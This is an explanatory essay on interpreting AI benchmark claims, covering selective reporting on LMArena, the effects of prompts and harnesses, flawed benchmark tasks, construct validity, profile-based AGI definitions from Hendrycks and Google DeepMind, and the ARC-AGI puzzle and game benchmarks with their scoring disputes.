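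As LMArena says, noise can explain the gap between the identical copies, but noise is also why picking the best of many scores inflates the result. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. At that level of noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's smaller figure is plausible if each version gets more votes. An extra 21 points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equally good model only from 50% to 53%, but it could move the model several places up the ranking.

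Willison complained that the Arena's first response didn't address companies publishing only their best score. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This would correct much of the inflation, but readers still wouldn't see the scores of discarded versions, since LMArena's September 2025 policy lists only generally available models.

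Private testing also gives developers examples of what the site's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues made such examples 70% of a model's additional training data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. The experiment still illustrates how a developer can raise a score without improving the model much in general.

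### Which settings

Changing the prompt alone can move a model past a large share of human candidates. Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer them, and it got 70.9% right. With a carefully written prompt that included sample questions and answers, it got 79.5% right. Relative to people who passed the exam, its multiple-choice score rose from about the 48th percentile to the 82nd.

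Developers can reasonably look for a good prompt, just as candidates can practise for an exam. But if they try fifty prompts and publish the best result on the same questions, they are again picking a lucky score. OpenAI avoided this with GPT-4 by designing the test setup on one group of exams and reporting results on others. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) reported that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of a practice exam correctly and stated that this was with the best prompt and settings, so readers at least knew how to interpret the score.

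Bommarito and Katz also asked GPT-3.5 to rank the four options for each question. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time, but random guessing would get 50%. Counting the top two choices would therefore give a much higher score for the same answers, and readers might not notice that the score from guessing had doubled from 25% to 50%.

A harness can also run a model several times and submit its most common answer. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, unlike counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds. A customer could therefore use it too, at five times the cost.

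When companies don't explain their settings, outsiders have to guess. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores on it, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Epoch's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. In a comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested that extra computing, tools or majority voting might explain the higher scores, but it didn't know. Scores can still vary widely with the settings. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle benchmark on the same day, with two different harnesses.

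Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports its settings well. It gives the full prompt and states that the model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and must submit an answer before it has used a million tokens. Testers can also check their harness against someone else's results. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety first reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also documented its hardware, which can affect results on programming tasks.

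### Whether the questions are sound

OpenAI had recommended the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

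Some faults lower scores, like the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. Other faults raise scores because the tests check too little and let unfinished solutions pass. This second kind of fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

OpenAI estimates that 30% of all the tasks are broken. If so, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some of those solutions may have been good, while others may have been incomplete or reproduced from the training data. The true share of broken tasks may be higher, since the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

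FrontierMath had similar flaws, even though expert mathematicians had written and checked it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

All the models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The faulty version had therefore ranked the models' mathematical ability fairly well but understated it. Someone who compares an old score with a new one will mistake some of the correction for progress. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters when comparing its models with others.

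### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Even a benchmark without errors may not measure the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a definition of what they measured, but that experts disagree about 47.8% of the things defined. Only 53.4% came with evidence that the test was a valid measure. Only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of the others can't easily tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

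The review also found that 38.2% of the benchmarks used human exams or other existing material. Such material can leave gaps in what a benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can calculate with harder ones.

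These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers rated the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review covered conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies released on their own.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to check what benchmarks measure by comparing models' scores across them. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on these tests should be more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of something else. If a new model does far better than its rivals on one mathematics benchmark but not on any other, it may be good at that benchmark rather than at mathematics.

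### A checklist for reading a published score

- Look for tests that are missing from the announcement, especially ones the company reported for its previous model, and for results from independent testers.
- Find out exactly who the comparison group was. If the claim is about qualified professionals, the group should consist of qualified professionals.
- Ask how many versions and prompts the developer tried, and whether it tested the winner again on new questions.
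- Look for a margin of error. If there isn't one, don't read much into a gap of a few points.
- Check the prompt, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and whether customers can use the same settings.
- Check which version of the benchmark the score is for, and whether anyone has audited the questions and the marking.
- Find out who paid for the benchmark, who ran the test, and who had access to the questions.

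## Measuring a profile of cognitive abilities against people

A single exam mark can hide weaknesses, even when its publisher made every choice fairly. Six chatbots averaged about 76% on a school chemistry test, slightly better than the students, but they usually missed some questions that most students got right. Some researchers would replace the single mark with a profile, testing many separate mental abilities and comparing the system with people on each one. Psychologists do much the same for patients with head injuries, because a patient may speak and calculate normally but be unable to remember that morning.

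### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Physical abilities, such as a robot's grip or balance, don't count. The paper also rejects economic definitions, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for the theory is about a century of factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose scores for vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, as do scores for rotating shapes in the head and imagining how paper folds, but any verbal test correlates with any spatial test at only 0.3. A psychologist would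 infer two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial, and a weaker factor common to both. The full theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a set of broad abilities above them, and the general factor *g* at the top. Nearly all the major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow it, at least implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the theory to define ten domains worth 10 points each, then scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on them. The table gives an example task for each domain and the points each model received.

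| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
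| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

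(The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.) GPT-5's profile is jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The zero is expected, since the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Developers work around the gap by giving the model a long record of earlier work to reread, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on jobs that build up days or weeks of detail. The zero points to a real weakness, though an employer may not care how a system remembers things as long as it does. A law or medical exam would not have revealed this weakness, because those exams test what candidates already know, not whether they can learn something new and recall it later.

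### How to read 57%

GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI or outperformed 57% of people. A percentile requires a sample of people who took the same tests, and Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists this framework among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Full marks are also a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone highly proficient in every domain, which takes more than a degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower.

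The framework specifies tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the framework harder to train for than a published benchmark. A developer who memorised every example would gain little, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't count solving the examples as solving the task. They also advise graders to rephrase questions in case the originals have leaked. But two careful graders could reach different totals, and we would need to know how much graders tend to disagree before we could tell whether a three-point gap between two models reflects a real difference.

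The weights matter more. Within the ten domains, planning and drawing circles quickly with a mouse are worth one point each, while transcribing speech is worth four. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Recalculating from their table gives GPT-5 a score of about 51% if long-term memory storage counts for 20% and the other nine domains share the rest equally. The score is 79% if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count for 20% each and the other six domains share the remaining 20%. Someone who equates intelligence with academic ability might well prefer the second set of weights.

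The scores are also out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 19 August 2026. The 57% is therefore one older model's score and shouldn't be taken as a score for the models that companies now describe as AGI.

### One missing ability

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, long-term memory storage. It can't learn its user's name, yet its ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is still 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

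Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out that both are members of one family, the generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score between 0 and 1, and p sets how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. For two domains with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the three means are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. Fourati sees no reason to settle on one value of p, so he averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1. He used the first version of the domain scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%.

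| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The drop from 58% to 24% comes from the assumption that strength in one domain can't make up for the absence of another. Half of Fourati's range lies below p = 0, where a single domain score near zero brings the result close to zero. A system with a zero in any domain therefore gets almost no credit from that half, however good it is at everything else. By my arithmetic, a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in one would get about 38%, less than the 40% for a system that scored 40% in every domain.

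The result also depends on a second, less obvious choice, which is to replace any zero with a floor of one millionth. Fourati does this so that the formula still works for negative p. GPT-5 has a score of zero, so its geometric mean should be zero, but the table shows 16% because the tenth root of a millionth is about 0.25. Fourati nonetheless calls the floor small enough not to affect the scores. On the later set of scores, his method gives GPT-5 about 23% with this floor and about 36% with a floor of 1%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth, so the 24% is less precise than it looks.

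The measure is also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. On the later scores, that change raises the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60%, but raises the average over Fourati's range from 23% to about 54%. If memory is the bottleneck, this sensitivity is appropriate, and a modest improvement in memory could make the system far more useful.

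Fourati's evidence that it is right is weak. He notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. He also notes that GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a different reasoning benchmark. But a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Harder puzzles would have lowered the benchmark scores without changing the domain scores.

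He also points to people, whose abilities depend on each other and who tend to be impaired when one is extremely weak. This is plausible for memory but not for hearing. A deaf professor might score zero on auditory processing, and a plain geometric mean would then put her general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. No single value of p can distinguish the abilities that limit nearly everything a mind does from those that don't.

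A simpler fix is to set a minimum score for each ability that the definition treats as essential, just as a learner driver has to pass both the theory test and the road test. Hendrycks and colleagues don't set minimums, but they warn that a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

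Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026 as a follow-up to the company's Levels of AGI. The paper also lists ten abilities, called faculties, but it draws broadly on cognitive science and neuroscience rather than on one theory of test scores. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing that an answer is a guess. Executive functions include planning and holding back a habitual response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

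Speed isn't on the list, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, across all the faculties.

The proposed evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Developers should not have access to the tasks beforehand, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people, and their formats should vary so that a system can't do well just by being good at multiple choice.

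In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). This group is broader than the "skilled adults" in Levels of AGI, and much easier to beat at tasks that people need training to do.

Finally, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives ten percentiles, each with a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues don't combine them into an overall score, which avoids the dispute about means. But they still need one score per faculty, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give a test of remembering facts relative to a test of remembering events. This is a smaller problem than weighting the faculties themselves.

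According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty shows significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would fail that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in 11. The standard therefore requires a more even profile than the great majority of people in the sample have. That may be sensible for AGI, but it is stricter than matching a typical person.

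Measuring the top of the scale requires a large sample. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. With 500 participants, only five people would score above that cutoff on each faculty, so one unusually good or tired participant could shift it. Burnell and colleagues say such a result would need further scrutiny.

So far the framework is a plan. Burnell and colleagues present three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, and judge existing benchmarks insufficient for profiling real ones. Many benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on them, and coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition has large gaps.

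### What the Kaggle competition produced

To fill some of those gaps, Google launched a competition on its data-science site Kaggle the day after the paper's date. The company's announcement, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, invited entrants to design tests of the four poorly covered faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

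One of the four grand prizes went to two researchers at Eros GenAI for a benchmark named GAUGE, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026). GAUGE tests whether a model can tell how sure it should be of an answer, and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure.

These are separate skills. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says each time that it is 60% sure, and gets 60 right. Its stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly. Now suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so the model should decline every time. If it answers all 100 anyway, it scores 60 − 120 = −60 points, even though its stated confidence was accurate. In a hospital, declining when the risk of error is too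 high matters at least as much as stating confidence accurately.

The researchers tried GAUGE on eight models from four families, with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The announcement gives no scores and mentions no human participants. It is also the winner's own account, written to promote the company.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, a preprint from April 2026, describes 452 items across the competition's five faculties, from 60 on attention to 116 on social cognition. Follow-up probes on every item measure how well a model monitors itself. The researchers registered their plans for the tasks for these five faculties in advance, which makes it harder to pick the flattering results afterwards. They developed a sixth task during the competition to test whether a model adjusts its behaviour to stated rewards and penalties, and they label it exploratory.

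*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that users of the forum Hacker News accused another grand-prize winner of submitting AI-generated work. The piece is second-hand and doesn't name the entry, so it is poor evidence about what happened. Even if a model wrote a benchmark's description, the benchmark could still be good. Checking its questions and trying them on people would show whether it is.

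New tests of neglected abilities are useful, but they cover only the first stage of the protocol. Calculating a percentile for any real system still requires the second stage, in which a large, representative group of people takes the same tests.

### Human tests again?

Both frameworks are open to the same objection as exams. Psychologists identified the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities from correlations among people's test scores, and a task that isolates one ability in a person may not isolate it in a model. Neither framework establishes measurement invariance, which requires that a score mean the same thing for people and models.

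Working memory shows how this can go wrong. When a psychologist reads out a list of nonsense words and asks for them in alphabetical order, the person has to hold them in mind, and most people can manage only a few. When a tester types the list into a language model, the words stay in the model's input while it answers, so the task is closer to sorting a written list than to remembering one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory in text, but those marks probably don't reflect the ability psychologists had in mind.

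The objection also applies to the choice of abilities. A list based on human minds leaves out anything people can't do, and it may include abilities that a machine doesn't need.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good answer for their own definition, since anyone who defines AGI as matching an educated adult has to test the abilities that such adults have. But it doesn't help someone who prefers Legg and Hutter's formula, which deliberately leaves people out, or who wants to know what work a system can do.

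Burnell and colleagues call their list of abilities a starting point. They expect that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop others the list doesn't cover. They also judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how. On that view, it doesn't matter that a model sorts the words without memorising them, provided that it can do whatever people use working memory for. But whether it can do so still needs evidence, because a tester can't tell from the sorted list alone whether the model will keep track of a long negotiation.

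Tools raise the same issue. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that if a system has web access, questions about historical events test its ability to search rather than its memory. They propose giving the human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but it compares how well people and the system search and still doesn't test memory.

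Both frameworks improve on exams by deliberately including things that people find easy, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 scored 57% on a battery of tasks, many of them simple, during the same period that it scored above 90% on medical licensing questions. Google DeepMind's protocol would also fix the comparison group in advance, a safeguard that GPT-4's bar exam result lacked.

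Neither group has yet shown that the scores mean the same thing for models as for people. Researchers could start by checking whether models' scores on different tests of attention correlate. If they don't, a percentile for "attention" would mean little. Researchers could then check whether a low score on a faculty predicts failure at work that seems to need it. Burnell and colleagues find it plausible that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but say the research to establish such links still has to be done.

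Until then, a profile is more useful for refuting a claim of AGI than for supporting one. If a company says that its system matches an educated adult, but the system can't learn a new procedure and apply it a few days later, even with the tools the company provides, the claim is false under that definition. If the system beats most people on all ten faculties, it has passed a demanding test, but someone still has to check whether those scores predict its performance on unfamiliar problems and real work. For deployment, Burnell and colleagues regard tests of the actual job as essential.

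## Measuring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

A profile of abilities records what a system can do when tested, but not how much help it needed to reach that level. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that this omission undermines most AI tests. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by training it on enough data or building in enough knowledge, so a high score may reflect what they supplied more than the system's intelligence.

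Chollet, then at Google, uses chess as an example. A person needs general abilities to learn chess, but a program can excel at it without them if its developers write the strategy into it or have it play millions of games. Chollet concludes that a machine's skill at a task, however hard, never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the tasks differ from that practice. He doesn't claim that this is the one true definition. He also regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, which fits badly with announcements that AGI has or hasn't arrived. But the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he later co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

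### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

I = average over tasks of [w × s × D / (P + E)]

Here w is the value someone places on a task and s is the skill the system reaches at it. P stands for prior knowledge, meaning how much of a solution the system contained before it met the task. E stands for experience, or how much relevant information it took in while learning. D is the generalisation difficulty, which is how much of a good solution goes beyond what the training examples show. (The full version also averages over the different sets of lessons that could teach each task.)

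Suppose two systems learn a new card game with w = 1 and D = 0.5, and both reach a skill of 0.8. System A started with P = 0.1 and needed E = 0.3, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1. System B started with P = 0.7 and needed E = 0.9, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.6 = 0.25. A's result is four times as high as B's, even though they play equally well. If the final test only repeated hands from the practice games, D would be 0 and so would both results.

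Chollet bases D, P and E on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same problem. In 2010 the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to get around it with the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, in which a program generates small artificial worlds where an agent can earn rewards and penalties. The worlds get more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. But in a 2011 trial of a simplified version, a basic trial-and-error algorithm called Q-learning did about as well as people. Nobody thinks Q-learning has human-level general intelligence, so at least the simplified version failed to measure some of what general intelligence involves.

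Chollet rejects a universal scale of intelligence. He argues that people are specialists too, because we are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and hopeless in four. He wants to compare machines with people on tasks within human reach that require only the knowledge people are born with.

### The first two sets of puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced a set of such tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and then a new grid without its partner. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second grid has the same lines, but every area they enclose is yellow. The test-taker has to work out this rule and apply it to the new grid, getting every cell right.

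Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits the benefit of experience. The designers also tried to equalise prior knowledge by using only ideas that developmental psychologists say people have from birth or soon after. These include that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes have an inside and an outside. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols.

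Programs made slow progress on these puzzles, which take people about 30 seconds each on average. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test. That December, OpenAI showed an early version of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), this version reached 75% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $1,000. About a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at 49 cents per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, a difference that accuracy scores don't show.

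ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps, and people take about five minutes on each. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24%. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

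ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without saying where they came from or which colour each number represented. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours the puzzles use. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in its training data, but it doesn't show that the developers were targeting the test, or how much the puzzles raised the score.

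### Games without instructions

For the third version, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing happens until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. In one game, the player has to find out by playing that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

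When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its instructions told the model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to submit a move. They didn't explain what the keys did or what counted as winning. The player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

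ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practicing on the public games helps only a little. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls "semi-private" because they have to be sent to the companies' computers.

### How the scoring works

The launch paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level as follows:

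S = min(1, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the human baseline, the number taken by the second-best of about ten first-time players. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. An AI that needs fewer actions than the baseline still gets 100%, and one that doesn't finish the level gets zero.

Later levels count for more, with each level's weight equal to its number. The table shows a made-up game with five levels.

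| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15, so the AI scores 4.11/15, or 27.4%, although it completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average of the AI's scores on all the games.

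In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median result among people who completed the level, because a single lucky run could set too high a standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level to 115%, so that a very good level can make up for a slightly poor one, but the score for a whole game is still capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports an effect on scores of about half a percentage point.

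ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize dropped or revised games that fewer than two people solved, so the selection guaranteed the 100%. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, ARC Prize reports 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. On one game everyone who tried succeeded, but on another only two of 14 people did.

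The contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI compares the successes of a group of people with one model's average. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 estimates that an average person would score between 40% and 80%, and OpenAI estimates 48% for the public games. Momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce the gap they wanted. That is too harsh, since ARC Prize published its rules and its selection does show that people can learn each game without special training.

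### From under 1% to 62.7%

The best model at release scored 0.37% in the first version of the paper and 0.50% in the April revision. The table shows later scores on the semi-private games, all measured with ARC Prize's own harness.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (at release, revised score) | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
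| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | OpenAI | 62.7% |

After testing Opus 4.8, ARC Prize changed the instructions to invite models more clearly to leave themselves notes for the next turn. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the later gains may therefore come from the new wording, though it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%.

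The squared formula also makes the 62.7% score hard to interpret. A model would get about that score if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels carrying 62.7% of the weight and failed the rest. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so the lost points probably come mainly from levels the model never worked out.

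### 62.7% or 99.9%?

The dispute over the harness began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that ARC Prize's harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. The model reasons in private before each move, but the harness discarded this reasoning afterward. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

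OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its start. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is for the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones used for Opus 5. The article also reports Chollet's reply, in which he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

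ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports the scores and total costs for six reasoning levels in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows four of these levels, with costs to the nearest $100.

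| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter run with reasoning set to none still beat the best Standard run by 34 points. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from how the adapter handles the record of earlier turns.

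The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every model gets the same interface, which makes comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. If a model needs its developer's memory system to learn a simple game, it has a weakness that doesn't show up in the 99.9% score. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the memory system another "capability contortion".

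The case for 99.9% is that people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that erases a model's reasoning after every move puts it at an odd disadvantage. The adapter also resembles what customers use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' claims that Astra's scores depended on "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize describes an adapter that changes what the model can remember and gives it no hints about the games.

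Hints of that kind can greatly raise a model's score. Before launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then test the harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize had good reason to exclude human strategies that work on some games and not others. That reason doesn't apply to a general memory feature, which may be why Chollet accepts it.

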